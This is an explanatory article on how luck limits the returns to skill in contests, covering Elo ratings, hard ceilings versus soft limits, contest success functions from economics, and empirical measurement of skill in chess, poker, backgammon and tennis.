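# Luck and noise in contests as a ceiling on the returns to skill

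## What does it mean for luck to cap what skill can win?

A contest is any situation in which sides compete and the conduct of each affects who wins, such as a chess game, a football match, a lawsuit or a battle. Chance usually affects the result too, so the better side sometimes loses. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, define the "returns to skill" as the degree to which differences in skill within a population of players determine their results, and they treat luck as whatever is left over. Returns to skill vary widely between contests. The world's best chess player is all but certain to beat a beginner, while the world's best poker player can easily lose a single hand to one. In some contests, the better side's chance of winning may never exceed some limit below 100%, however much better that side becomes. Whether a contest has such a limit matters to courts that must distinguish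 gambling from games of skill, and to anyone judging how much a large advantage in intelligence would help in a conflict.

The win probability is the chance that a given side wins one contest. Noise is everything, such as dice, weather or a referee's mistake, that affects the result apart from the two sides' skill, effort and resources. The edge is what the better side gains per round, on average, from being better. Where every round ends in a win or a loss, one can state the edge as the win probability minus one half, so a player who wins 53% of games has an edge of three percentage points. In a game for money, it is the average sum the player wins per round.

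Luck and skill are not two ends of one scale. The Duelist's *You Really Can't Win Them All* (1997), an essay from a magazine for players of trading-card games, illustrates this with a game called rando-chess. Two people play ordinary chess, but after each turn the player rolls two dice and wins at once on a 12. The game still contains all the skill of chess. But if a grandmaster needs twenty moves to mate a novice, the players make about forty rolls on the way, and the chance of at least one 12 is about 68%. The grandmaster wins the third of games that the dice leave alone and roughly half of the others, some 66% in all. (A sensible grandmaster would learn to mate faster, and so give the dice fewer chances.)

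### Where the noise comes from

Dice and cards are the obvious sources of luck. Gilbert and Wells take two more from the book *Characteristics of Games*. One is simultaneous choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. The game has no physical randomness, but a player who picks each sign a third of the time, unpredictably, will break even on average against any opponent. The other is the way human performance fluctuates when a problem is too hard. In the book's example, one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of pi at that position, which is fixed but which a human can only guess.

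The difference between the noise in the pi game and the noise in dice matters when one player is far more skilled than the other. A player with a fast enough computer would never miss a digit of pi, but no amount of thought helps anyone predict a fair roll. Irreducible uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty about an outcome that no better information or reasoning could remove. Some of what looks like luck between two ordinary players would turn out to be ignorance if one of them became much stronger, but it is often hard to establish how much.

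### The Elo rating

The Elo rating is the usual way of turning a gap in skill into a win probability. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised it for American chess, and many other games and sports have since adopted it. Each player has a number, and only the difference between two numbers matters. *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts* (2023) gives the standard formula for a player rated A against a player rated B:

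W(A, B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, every 400 points of lead multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A 400-point lead therefore gives odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives odds of 100 to 1, or 0.99. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 0.64.

In chess these figures are expected scores, with a draw counting as half a win. Expected scores differ greatly from win rates in games between leading players. Gilbert and Wells analysed some 65,000 such games and found that 44.1% ended in a draw. At that rate an expected score of 0.64 means about 42% wins, 44% draws and 14% losses.

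After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, k, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With k at 32, a favourite who leads by 400 points gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a loss. Ratings keep changing this way until they predict results about as well as they can.

The formula assumes that each player has a steady level of skill, performs somewhat above or below it on the day, and wins by performing better than the opponent. Elo assumed that performances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 200 points. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) notes that chess officials and statisticians later replaced the bell curve with the logistic curve in the formula above purely because it was easier to compute. The two curves give nearly the same odds for moderate rating gaps, but at a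 lead of 800 points the bell curve gives the underdog about one chance in 430 and the logistic curve about one in 100. A rating formula's predictions therefore deserve little weight for gaps far wider than those on which it has been tested.

### Hard ceilings and soft limits

Under Elo's formula, a player's expected score approaches 100% as their rating lead grows, but never reaches it. Going from level to 400 points ahead adds 41 percentage points to the expected score, the next 400 add 8, and the 400 after that add less than one. A large enough lead can still raise the expected score above any figure below 100%, so noise of this sort sets a soft limit, which slows the approach to certain victory but does not prevent it. Gilbert and Wells point out that even a random number generator would beat Magnus Carlsen, the player with the highest chess rating on record, given several lifetimes of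 the universe.

A hard ceiling is a win probability below 100% that no amount of extra skill can exceed. Suppose a coin flip settles half of all games and the better player wins all the others. The better player then wins 75% of games overall (25% from the coin flips and 50% from the rest), however large the gap in skill, because skill doesn't affect the coin flips. If the coin settles a share c of the games, the ceiling is 1 − c/2.

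Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, constructed almost exactly this game. They took more than four million real chess results and replaced a random half with coin flips, as a benchmark for "half luck". They note that win probabilities in the hybrid game stay between 0.25 and 0.75, although Elo's formula would let them range from 0 to 1. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a variant called coin-chess, in which a three-sided coin either gives the win to one of the two players or sends them to the chessboard. If the three sides are equally likely, no player can expect to win more than two thirds of the time. Rock-paper-scissors also has a ceiling, an expected score of one half, but the opponent imposes it by choosing at random. A player can score higher against an opponent who falls into patterns.

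The two sorts of limit are surprisingly hard to distinguish by looking at results. The table compares ordinary chess with two noisier versions. In one, a coin toss decides half the games. In the other, each player's form varies twice as widely from day to day, so 800 replaces 400 in the formula.

| Lead in Elo points | Ordinary chess | Coin settles half the games | Form varies twice as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
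| 100 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1,600 | 0.9999 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The last two columns nearly coincide up to a lead of 200 points. By 1,600 points, one game has levelled off at 75% and the other is close to 100%. Someone who had seen only close matches could not tell the two games apart, and most matches are close. In the chess data of Duersch and colleagues, the average gap between opponents was 113 points.

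A model may cap what skill can win only because the modeller chose a convenient assumption. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) studies leagues in which the weaker team always has the same upset probability, q, whatever the difference in strength. In the long run, the strongest team in such a league cannot win more than a share 1 − q of its games. This ceiling follows directly from the assumption, and the paper lists relative strength among the aspects of real competition that the model leaves out. Economists also choose whether to build in a ceiling when they write down a contest success function, a formula that turns the efforts or strengths of two sides into win probabilities.

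### Where skill runs out

Skill can also reach a limit in games without luck. Noughts and crosses is so simple that a patient child can learn to play it perfectly, and, according to The Duelist, two people who can do so will always draw. Even a genius cannot beat that child, because there is nothing more to learn about the game.

Unlike the coin's limit, this one applies only against an opponent who has also learned the game. An expert will keep beating people who blunder, but in the coin-flip game the better player can't win more than 75% of the time, however weak the opponent.

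How soon extra skill stops helping depends on the size of the game. *rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, calls a domain rich relative to a given intelligence if its strategies are too many and too irregular for that intelligence to find all the best ones, and if its known rules do not easily allow a proof that some goal is out of reach. The entry puts noughts and crosses at the narrow end of a spectrum, followed by chess and Go, with the real world at the far end. It places "real-world" noughts and crosses beyond Go, presumably because a player across an actual table can do things the rules don't cover, such as distracting the opponent. For chess, nobody knows how much better perfect play would be than the best play so far.

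### What repetition does

All of this concerns a single game. Over many games luck tends to cancel, and there is a simple law for how fast.

Suppose two sides play N independent rounds. In each round the better side gains e on average (its edge), with standard deviation s. After N rounds its average lead is N × e. The spread due to luck grows more slowly, because bad luck in one round often offsets good luck in another. Since the rounds are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up to N × s², so the standard deviation for the whole series is s × √N. Ben-Naim and Hengartner, in *How to Choose a Champion*, apply the same reasoning to a sports league. A team's average number of wins grows in proportion to the number of games, the spread grows with the square root of that number, and the distribution of wins approaches a bell curve.

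The better side ends up behind only if luck has gone against it by more than its average lead. Measured in standard deviations, that lead is N × e divided by s × √N, which simplifies to e × √N / s. This gives the square-root law:

chance of being ahead after N rounds ≈ Φ(e × √N / s)

Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so Φ(0) is 0.5, which is always the chance of winning for a side with no edge. Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98.

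The law can be checked against poker. Duersch and colleagues estimate that, among regular players of two-person online poker, someone one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 53.3% of matches and needs 105 matches to have a 75% chance of being ahead. Here the edge e is 0.033, s is almost 0.5 and the square root of 105 is about 10.2, so the law gives Φ(0.68), which is 75%. To raise the chance to 98%, the same player would need a little over 900 matches. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of s/e, so halving the edge quadruples it.

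By the same law, a hard ceiling on one game may matter little over a series. In the coin-flip game, the better player has at most a 75% chance of winning a single game, but is ahead after nine games about 95% of the time and after twenty-five games over 99% of the time. The LessWrong post makes a related point with deca-chess, in which whoever wins more of ten games takes the match. The better player wins more often than in one game of chess, though the knowledge required is the same. All this depends on the rounds being independent, since a chance event that affects many rounds at once does not average out.

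### What to ask of a contest

A win rate alone shows little about luck. If one side wins 53% of the time, the two sides could be chess players 21 rating points apart, or a flawless player and a hopeless one in a game where a coin flip settles 94% of the rounds. Telling such cases apart requires knowing how much luck a single round holds and whether that luck sets a hard ceiling or only a soft limit on what skill can win. The number of rounds also matters, because an edge too small to notice in one round may be decisive over a thousand.

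The remaining question, and the easiest to overlook, is how far apart the two sides are in skill. Gilbert and Wells observe that online video games match opponents so closely that almost everyone wins about half the time. Nobody concludes that those games are pure luck, because occasionally a professional meets a novice and easily beats them.

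## Which models of a contest contain a ceiling?

None of the formulas that economists commonly use for contests contains a hard ceiling. If one side's strength grows without limit while the noise stays the same, its win probability approaches 100%. To get a ceiling, a modeller has to let pure chance settle a share of the outcomes or limit how strong a side can become.

Contest success functions are used to study advertising, lobbying, patent races, lawsuits and war. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare them to production functions, which give a firm's output from its inputs. In a contest, the output is a side's probability of winning, and the opponent's input reduces it. In the formulas below, x is the stronger side's strength and y is the weaker side's. Strength may mean troops, money, hours of work or skill.

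### The ratio form

Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying for government favours, published the most widely used formula in 1980:

win probability = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls the exponent r the decisiveness parameter because it determines how much an advantage in force contributes to success. At r = 0 the contest is a fair lottery. As r grows without limit, the stronger side's probability of winning approaches 1, however small its advantage.

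Under this formula, the better side's odds of winning are (x/y)^r, so a 99% chance of winning, or odds of 99 to 1, requires a strength ratio of 99^(1/r). That ratio is about 10 to 1 when r = 2, 99 to 1 when r = 1, and 9,801 to 1 when r = 0.5. There is still no ceiling at r = 0.5, but a side with ten times its opponent's strength loses about a quarter of the time.

The case r = 1 can describe two firms running experiments in search of a new design, where the patent goes to the firm with the single best result. If one firm runs x experiments, the other runs y, and all the experiments are equally promising, each is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins with probability x/(x + y). Jia and colleagues credit the general version of this result to Baye and Hoppe. A firm must run 99% of the experiments to have a 99% chance of winning the patent.

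### The difference form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out an odd consequence of the ratio form. A side that commits nothing loses everything, even if its opponent commits almost nothing. Yet nations do sometimes surrender in the hope of keeping something, and a victor finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils. Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two sides:

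win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(k(y − x)))

Here exp(z) is the number 2.718... raised to the power z, and k has the same role as r in the ratio form. In this difference form, an army of 1,100 has the same chance against 1,000 as an army of 200 has against 100. In the ratio form with r = 1, the army of 1,100 wins 52% of the time and the army of 200 wins 67%. With k = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, a 99% chance of winning requires a lead of 115 units and a 99.9% chance requires a lead of 173, so the difference form also has no ceiling.

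Hirshleifer's other argument was that in war, an army gains enormously when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, so the return on each extra soldier should rise until the two sides are level and fall after that. The difference form has this property. In the ratio form with r = 3, returns start to fall once a force reaches 79% of the enemy's size, and with r at 1 or below they fall from the start. Ewerhart, an economist at the University of Zurich, makes the same criticism of the ratio form. Hirshleifer still expected the ratio form to suit an open, uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons stay effective, and the difference form to suit wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

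Elo's formula fits both forms. It is a difference form with k at about 0.0058 if one measures strength by the rating, and a ratio form with r = 1 if one measures strength by 10^(rating/400). Whether the ratio or the difference matters therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure strength. The choice has real consequences for armies and budgets, which have a natural scale, but skill has no natural scale.

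### Effort plus noise

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, writing in 1981 about workers who compete for promotion, started from the noise instead of the win probability. In their tournament each side's performance is its effort plus a random shock, and the better performance wins. The stronger side therefore loses only if the other side's shock exceeds its own by more than x − y:

win probability = chance that (weaker side's shock − stronger side's shock) is less than x − y

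This means there can be no hard ceiling. The difference between two shocks is always finite, so the chance that it exceeds the lead shrinks towards zero as the lead grows. This argument doesn't apply to the coin-flip game of the previous section, because a coin that overrides the chessboard acts like an infinitely large shock.

The formula for the win probability depends on how the shocks are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), it is the formula Elo first assumed. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that describes the largest of many random draws, it is exactly Hirshleifer's difference form.

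The ratio form arises when luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it. Suppose that the two performances are x × θ₁ and y × θ₂, where each θ is a positive random number. The stronger side wins if

x × θ₁ > y × θ₂

or, taking logarithms of both sides, if

ln x + ln θ₁ > ln y + ln θ₂

This is effort plus noise again, with ln x in place of x. If ln θ follows a Gumbel distribution whose spread is proportional to 1/r, the difference form applies to the logarithms, and

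win probability = 1 / (1 + exp(r(ln y − ln x))) = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The multiplier θ itself then follows what Jia and colleagues call the inverse exponential distribution, in which the chance that θ is below z is exp(−αz^(−r)). The constant α is the same for both sides, so it cancels. They report a proof that no other distribution gives the ratio form when a contest has more than two sides and the shocks are independent.

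So a smaller r means that luck is larger in proportional terms. With α set at 1, about one shock in a hundred multiplies a side's effort by 100 or more when r = 1, and by 10,000 or more when r = 0.5. This is why a 99% win probability takes an effort ratio of 9,801 when r = 0.5. Putting r at 0.5 for a real contest is a strong claim, because it implies that a small force will occasionally perform as though it were thousands of times its size. That may happen, but the measure of strength may also leave out something important.

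Another derivation uses no random events. A judge weights the first side's effort, x, by 1 − θ and the second side's, y, by θ, and awards the prize to the larger total. The judge knows θ, but the contestants know only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The first side wins whenever θ is below x/(x + y), which to the contestants has probability x/(x + y). This is the ratio form with r = 1, and Jia and colleagues attribute the idea to Corchón and Dahm. A contestant who could find out θ would know exactly how much effort was enough. The noise in such a contest comes from ignorance that could be reduced, so a more capable contestant might not face the same r as everyone else.

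### Thin tails and heavy tails

The size of the noise is only part of what matters. Suppose each side's shock follows a standard normal distribution, so that a typical shock is about 1. A lead of 10 units then makes victory practically certain, since the upset probability is below one in a trillion. Now replace the normal distribution with a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central hump but has such heavy tails (the far ends of the curve, where extreme values lie) that its standard deviation is infinite. The difference between two standard Cauchy shocks is itself a Cauchy variable of twice the width, so the win probability at a lead of 10 is

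1/2 + arctan(10/2)/π ≈ 0.94

The upset probability is now about 6%, and it falls only in inverse proportion to the lead, so cutting it to a tenth takes a lead ten times as large. The table gives the lead the stronger side needs under three kinds of noise, each in its standard form.

| Noise on each side | Lead for 90% | Lead for 99% | Lead for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
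| Gumbel | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Cauchy | 6.2 | 64 | 637 |

For incentives, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) does not rank contests by how much luck they hold. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) shows this by comparing two noise distributions on the range from −1 to 1. One is a triangle with its peak at zero. The other is V-shaped, with nothing at zero and most of the weight near the ends, and its variance is three times as large. In a two-player tournament, both produce the same effort in equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing course alone. This is because effort between equals depends on how often a small push would change the result, and near ties are equally common in both cases.

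The odds in near ties are a poor guide to the odds in lopsided contests, however. At a lead of 1, the upset probability is 1 in 24 with the triangular noise and 5 in 24 with the V-shaped noise. At a lead of 2 it is zero with both, because the shocks are bounded and luck can no longer make up the gap. Bounded noise therefore does not impose even a soft limit once the lead is large enough.

The person running a contest seldom knows the distribution of the noise. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) therefore looks for the prize schedule that guarantees the most effort when the designer knows very little about that distribution. Schedules that are best for a known distribution tend to concentrate incentives around a few places in the ranking, such as the boundary between winning and losing a bonus, so they do badly if the designer is wrong about the distribution.

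### A constant for luck

The formulas so far represent luck through an exponent or a distribution. A simpler way is to give each side some chance of winning for nothing. Balart, Chowdhury and Troumpounis (2017), in *Linking Individual and Collective Contests through Noise Level and Sharing Rules*, trace the following form to Dasgupta and Nti and to Amegashie:

win probability = (x + a) / (x + y + 2a)

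The constant a represents luck, so a side that makes no effort still has some chance of winning. *A contest success function with a tractable noise parameter* (Amegashie, 2006) recommends the form for studying luck against effort because, unlike Tullock's, it always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

The constant adds a units to each side's strength. Against an opponent of strength 1, a 99% win probability takes a strength of 99 when a = 0, 197 when a = 1 and 1,079 when a = 10. The constant can greatly increase the strength needed to reach a given win probability, but because it stays fixed as strength grows, the win probability still approaches 100%. A similar constant in the denominator alone allows for draws, like a third contestant with a fixed effort. The probability of a draw also approaches zero as one side's strength grows.

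The fixed amount a added to each side's strength also matters less as both strengths grow. With a = 1, a side of strength 2 beats a side of strength 1 60% of the time. If both strengths are a hundred times larger, the stronger side wins 66.6% of the time, almost the two thirds given by the ordinary ratio form. For the same reason, switching from thousands of dollars to dollars changes the win probability unless a is rescaled too.

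Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives a more general version from axioms, replacing x + a with b + c × x^r, where b and c may differ between contestants. Earlier axioms required win probabilities to stay the same when all efforts grew in proportion, which rules out an added constant such as a or b. Yu requires only that the relative influence of the contestants' efforts on one another's chances stay the same when efforts grow this way. Yu calls b a head start, which an organiser may have given on purpose, but the formula doesn't distinguish this from luck.

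### How a ceiling gets in

Balart and colleagues prefer a different formula, in which a fair lottery settles a share 1 − λ of contests and the ratio form with r = 1 settles the rest:

win probability = λ × x/(x + y) + (1 − λ)/2

This is the coin-flip game with efforts in place of chess ratings. Its ceiling is (1 + λ)/2, or 75% when λ = 0.5.

Balart and colleagues measure noise by how much a small percentage increase in effort raises the win probability when the sides are level. By that measure, the lottery mixture with λ = 0.5 and the ratio form with r = 0.5 are equally noisy, but only the lottery mixture has a hard ceiling.

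| Strength ratio | Ratio form, r = 0.5 | Lottery mixture, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

As with the two noisy versions of chess, close contests do not show which formula applies, because the two formulas differ by less than half a percentage point up to a strength ratio of 2.

A ceiling can also come from a bound on strength. If no side can be more than ten times as strong as its opponent, the stronger side's chance of winning under the ratio form is at most 91% with r = 1 and 76% with r = 0.5. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, builds in a subtler bound. A contestant's performance comes from either a good distribution or a bad one, and effort raises the chance that it comes from the good one. In Kirkegaard's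 example, a firm that searches more for a subcontractor is more likely to find a good one. Both distributions cover the same range of results, so even a firm that is sure to find a good subcontractor may lose to a rival with a bad one. Suppose a good subcontractor makes two attempts and submits the better, while a bad one makes only one. The firm's chance of beating a rival with a bad subcontractor is then at most two thirds.

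Noise that grows with strength can have a similar effect if it can make strength a disadvantage. Suppose each side's shock is normal, with a standard deviation equal to half its strength. As x grows, the stronger side's win probability tends to Φ(2), or about 98%. In the remaining 2% or so of cases, the shock is bad enough to make the stronger side's effort backfire, and a greater effort backfires more.

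Organisers sometimes have reason to impose a ceiling. In *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026), a designer with a limited share of prizes may multiply every win probability by a factor below 1. This weakens the incentive for extreme effort and so keeps everyone in the contest. With a factor of 0.8, even the best performer goes without a prize a fifth of the time.

Theorists who derive their formulas from axioms often exclude ceilings at the outset. In *Success functions in large contests*, Azrieli and Chambers (2024) study contests with a very large number of entrants, and one of their axioms is that the win probability tends to 1 as effort grows without limit. This is a reasonable assumption for many contests, but it means that the lack of a ceiling in such a theory is not evidence that real contests lack one.

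A ceiling does not always come from luck. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, propose a contest success function built from a cubic polynomial, cut off at 0 and 1. A contestant who exerts effort x against an opponent who makes no effort wins with probability 1/2 + x(c − bx), where c and b are positive constants. With both set to 1, the win probability peaks at 75% when x = 0.5, and more effort lowers it. Sorokin and Matros treat this mainly as a side effect of a convenient formula, though they note that a politician can advertise too much and an athlete can overtrain.

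### When strength costs money

A soft limit can stop a contestant almost as firmly as a hard one if strength is expensive. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides fight over a prize worth 400 to one and 100 to the other, each unit of effort costs 1, and the difference form applies with k = 0.04. The side that values the prize less spends nothing. The other spends about 66 and wins with probability 93.3%. It could reach 99% by spending another 49, but it doesn't, because the extra 5.7 percentage points are worth only 23 to it.

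Balart and colleagues set out the equilibrium of the ratio form with r = 1 for two sides that value the prize equally but have different unit costs of effort. Each side's effort is inversely proportional to its unit cost, so a side whose unit cost is a tenth of its opponent's exerts ten times the effort and wins 91% of the time. In the lottery mixture with λ = 0.5, the same side wins 70% of the time, and both sides exert half as much effort because effort settles only half the contests.

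The two sorts of limit have different effects as one side's cost of strength falls. In the ratio form, a side whose cost is a hundredth of its opponent's wins 99% of the time, and further reductions always help. In the lottery mixture, the lower-cost side never wins more than 75% of the time, however large its advantage.

In the ratio form, extra effort by the leader always reduces what the trailing side gains from a little more effort of its own. Sorokin and Matros call this suppression and argue that some real contests work the other way. For example, when patents are weak and ideas leak, a leading firm's research makes its rival's research more productive. Their cubic formula allows for both cases. A contestant whose advantage spills over to the opponent may have a harder time extending its lead than the ratio form implies, even if chance plays no larger part.

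### Estimating the formulas

The theory of contest success functions is far more developed than the evidence on which of them is right. Jia and colleagues describe several obstacles to gathering that evidence, most of which are relevant to whether a contest has a ceiling.

Researchers can rarely observe effort or strength directly. Studies of war have used numbers of troops or casualties as stand-ins, but morale, intelligence and logistics also help decide battles, and nobody has a good way to combine them with those counts. Whatever the measure leaves out ends up as noise. In the simplest case this pulls the estimate of r towards zero, so the contest appears to depend more on luck than it does.

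Results also affect effort. A basketball team that is far ahead rests its best players, and a team with no hope of the playoffs may stop trying. To limit the effect of this on its data, Hao Jia's study of American professional basketball left out games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, and all games after 31 March. This makes sense for estimating the effect of effort, but it removes some of the most lopsided games, which would show whether win probabilities level off.

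Even with good data, the formulas are hard to tell apart. Jia and colleagues cite one comparison in which the normal curve predicted considerably better than the logistic curve, and another, published a year later, in which the logistic curve did better on all six data sets. A later survey concluded that a statistical test would need an unrealistic amount of data to separate them. Jia and colleagues suggest comparing models by the probability each assigns to the observed results, averaged over all plausible values of its parameters. This is a sounder comparison, but only for the gaps in strength that the data contain.

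Very large gaps in strength are hard to estimate from wins and losses. The estimates are finite only if, however the contestants are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If one group has won every match against the other, the data fit better the further apart the groups are placed, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite. A perfect record against much weaker opponents therefore shows only that upsets are rare compared with the number of matches played. After 300 wins and no losses, an upset probability of 1% is still just about compatible with the results.

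## How can luck and skill in a game be measured?

Many countries ban or license games of chance but not games of skill, so their courts need a way to tell the two apart. American federal law on internet gambling, for instance, covers prizes that are "predominantly subject to chance". "Predominantly" can be read as "more than 50%", but Duersch and colleagues ask what the 50% would be a percentage of.

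### The spread of ratings

In a game of pure chance, past results do not help predict future ones, so all players should have the same rating. The more skill matters among the people who play, the more their ratings should differ. Duersch and colleagues therefore measure skill in a game by the standard deviation of its players' Elo ratings.

Duersch and colleagues start every player at a rating of zero and adjust the ratings after each match with the usual Elo update. They set the update's constant k to the value that makes the predictions in each game most accurate, which is 104 for Go, 57 for chess and about 5 for backgammon and poker. They then drop players with fewer than 25 matches and compute the standard deviation of the remaining ratings. When they replaced every result in three of their datasets with coin flips, the standard deviation fell below one rating point, as it should when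 skill plays no part.

To see what a game that is half luck looks like, they ran the same procedure on two artificial games. The first, 50%-chess, is the coin-flip version of chess from the first section. The second, 50%-deterministic, has a thousand simulated players in a fixed order of strength. A coin flip decides half the matches, and the stronger player wins the rest.

The real data include tournament chess from 2000 to 2016, men's professional tennis since 1968, Go games from a website and backgammon games from a European gaming site. The poker matches are two-player online tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee, which last until one player has all the chips. The table's last column gives the number of matches after which a player one standard deviation better than the opponent has a 75% chance of being ahead.

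| Game | Matches in data | Standard deviation of ratings | Win probability, one standard deviation better | Win probability, 99th against 1st percentile | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 222,334 | 279 | 83.3% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 614,714 | 219 | 77.9% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Chess | 4,253,630 | 172 | 72.9% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 50%-deterministic | simulated | 123 | 67.0% | 94.9% | 5 |
| 50%-chess | 4,253,630 | 45 | 56.4% | 79.4% | 27 |
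| Backgammon | 42,126 | 25 | 53.6% | 68.6% | 89 |
| Poker | 191,704 | 23 | 53.3% | 66.9% | 105 |

Backgammon and poker have a much smaller spread than both artificial games. To bring chess down to poker's spread, Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three quarters of the results with coin flips. When they started from the deterministic game, they had to replace about 85%. So even within this method, the share of luck in poker depends on the game of skill one starts from.

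A cruder method predicts each result from the player's average score so far. The weight on past results was 0.66 in Go, 0.44 in chess, 0.21 in backgammon and 0.18 in poker, much the same order as the other method gave. None of these weights is plausibly zero, so skill matters in all four games.

### How far to trust the numbers

In 50%-chess, a coin settles half the games, so the amount of luck is known and the game can be used to test the method. A player who scores 72.9% in chess should score about 61% in 50%-chess, which corresponds to a lead of 81 rating points. But the fitted ratings have a standard deviation of only 45.

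Much of the shortfall probably comes from the small values of k. Suppose a backgammon player wins 55% of matches against average opponents in the long run, which corresponds to a rating of 35. With k at 5.7, the player's rating reaches only about 6 after 25 matches and 20 after 100. Ratings in lucky games are therefore still bunched near zero when Duersch and colleagues measure them. When they kept only players with at least 100 matches, the standard deviation rose from 25 to 36 in backgammon and from 23 to 31 in poker, but only from 172 to 188 in chess. The number of matches needed fell from 89 to 41 in backgammon and from 105 to 59 in poker. People who play a hundred matches may also differ from those who stop at thirty. The order of the games hardly changed, but the figures in the table probably overstate the role of luck in backgammon and poker.

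Ratings would settle faster if they accounted for each player's luck. Edelkamp (2021), in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, criticises Duersch and colleagues for ignoring the deal in card games. Edelkamp's system for Skat, a German card game for three players, estimates the chance of winning with the cards a player was dealt. A win with a poor hand then raises the player's rating more than a win with a hand that almost anyone could win.

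The results also depend on what counts as one match. Tennis ranks above chess in the table, perhaps partly because small advantages on each point add up over the many points in a tennis match. *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) shows how much the length of a match matters. Players start with 1,500 chips in standard tournaments but only 500 in "hyper-turbo" ones. The forced bets are the same, so hyper-turbo matches usually finish after fewer hands, and players also have less time for each decision. The standard deviation of ratings falls from 22.9 in standard tournaments to 5.4 in hyper-turbo ones. A player at the 99th percentile beats one at the 1st in 66.9% of standard matches but only 54.4% of hyper-turbo ones.

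Lambrecht also found a slightly larger spread in Omaha, where players hold four private cards, than in Texas Hold'em, where they hold two. In standard tournaments, the spread was 28.6 for Omaha and 22.9 for Texas Hold'em, though only 153 Omaha players had enough matches to be included.

Finally, the spread of ratings depends on who plays. Hyper-turbo tournaments with a $60 entry fee have the same rules as those with a $3.50 fee, but their players' ratings have a standard deviation of 4.8 instead of 5.4. Lambrecht suggests that people who play for higher stakes are more experienced and so closer to one another in skill. The difference is small here, but Duersch and colleagues point out that if all chess players were equally good, their method would classify chess as a game of chance.

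### Looking for a ceiling

If coin flips replaced three quarters of chess results, no player could expect to win more than 62.5% of games. The comparison between this version of chess and poker matches only the spread of ratings among people who regularly played $3.50 poker tournaments, none of whom was perfect, so it doesn't show that a perfect poker player would face the same limit.

Elo's formula has only a soft limit, so it cannot represent a hard ceiling on the better player's chance of winning. The two artificial games show the errors this causes. In 50%-deterministic, the better player wins 75% of the time against any weaker opponent, but the fitted ratings imply 67% for a player one standard deviation ahead and 94.9% for a player at the 99th percentile against one at the 1st. In 50%-chess, they imply 79.4% for the same extreme pair, although nobody can expect to score more than 75%.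 When Duersch and colleagues built the coin flips into the formula, that figure fell to 72.4%. They note that this correction would not change their main results, and it doesn't change how the games rank, but the table's figures for very unequal players are unreliable.

Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, found the same weakness in matches between game-playing programs. Under Elo's formula, the rating gaps between neighbouring players should add up to the gap measured by matching the strongest directly against the weakest, but in their experiments the two differed. They suggested a win-probability curve with an upper bound below 100%, like the curves that psychologists use for exam questions.

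Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, fitted such a curve:

win probability = c/2 + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−βs))

Here s is the gap in skill, scaled so that a typical pair of players is 1 apart, and β determines how much that gap matters. As in the coin-flip game, a coin flip decides a share c of the contests, which limits how often the better player can win. Jerdee and Newman estimated c and β together for six sports and games (Scrabble, basketball, chess, tennis, football and a video game) and for nine social hierarchies, including those of captive mice and hyenas.

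The data from sports and games did not rule out that c is zero, and a model without the coin often predicted results about as well. This is weak evidence against a ceiling because most of the matches were fairly even. For many of the animals, whose contests are far more lopsided, the data showed clear signs of a ceiling. The mice's win probabilities, for example, level off well short of 100%. None of the datasets covers poker or backgammon, where a ceiling seems more likely than in chess.

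One can also put an upper limit on the share of games decided by luck without fitting a curve. Bewersdorff's *Games of Chance vs. Games of Skill* considers a two-player game with the same rules for both sides and no draws. Each player wins half of the games that chance decides, so if the better player wins with probability w, chance decides at most a share 2(1 − w) of the games. If the better player wins more than 75% of the time, for example, chance decides fewer than half.

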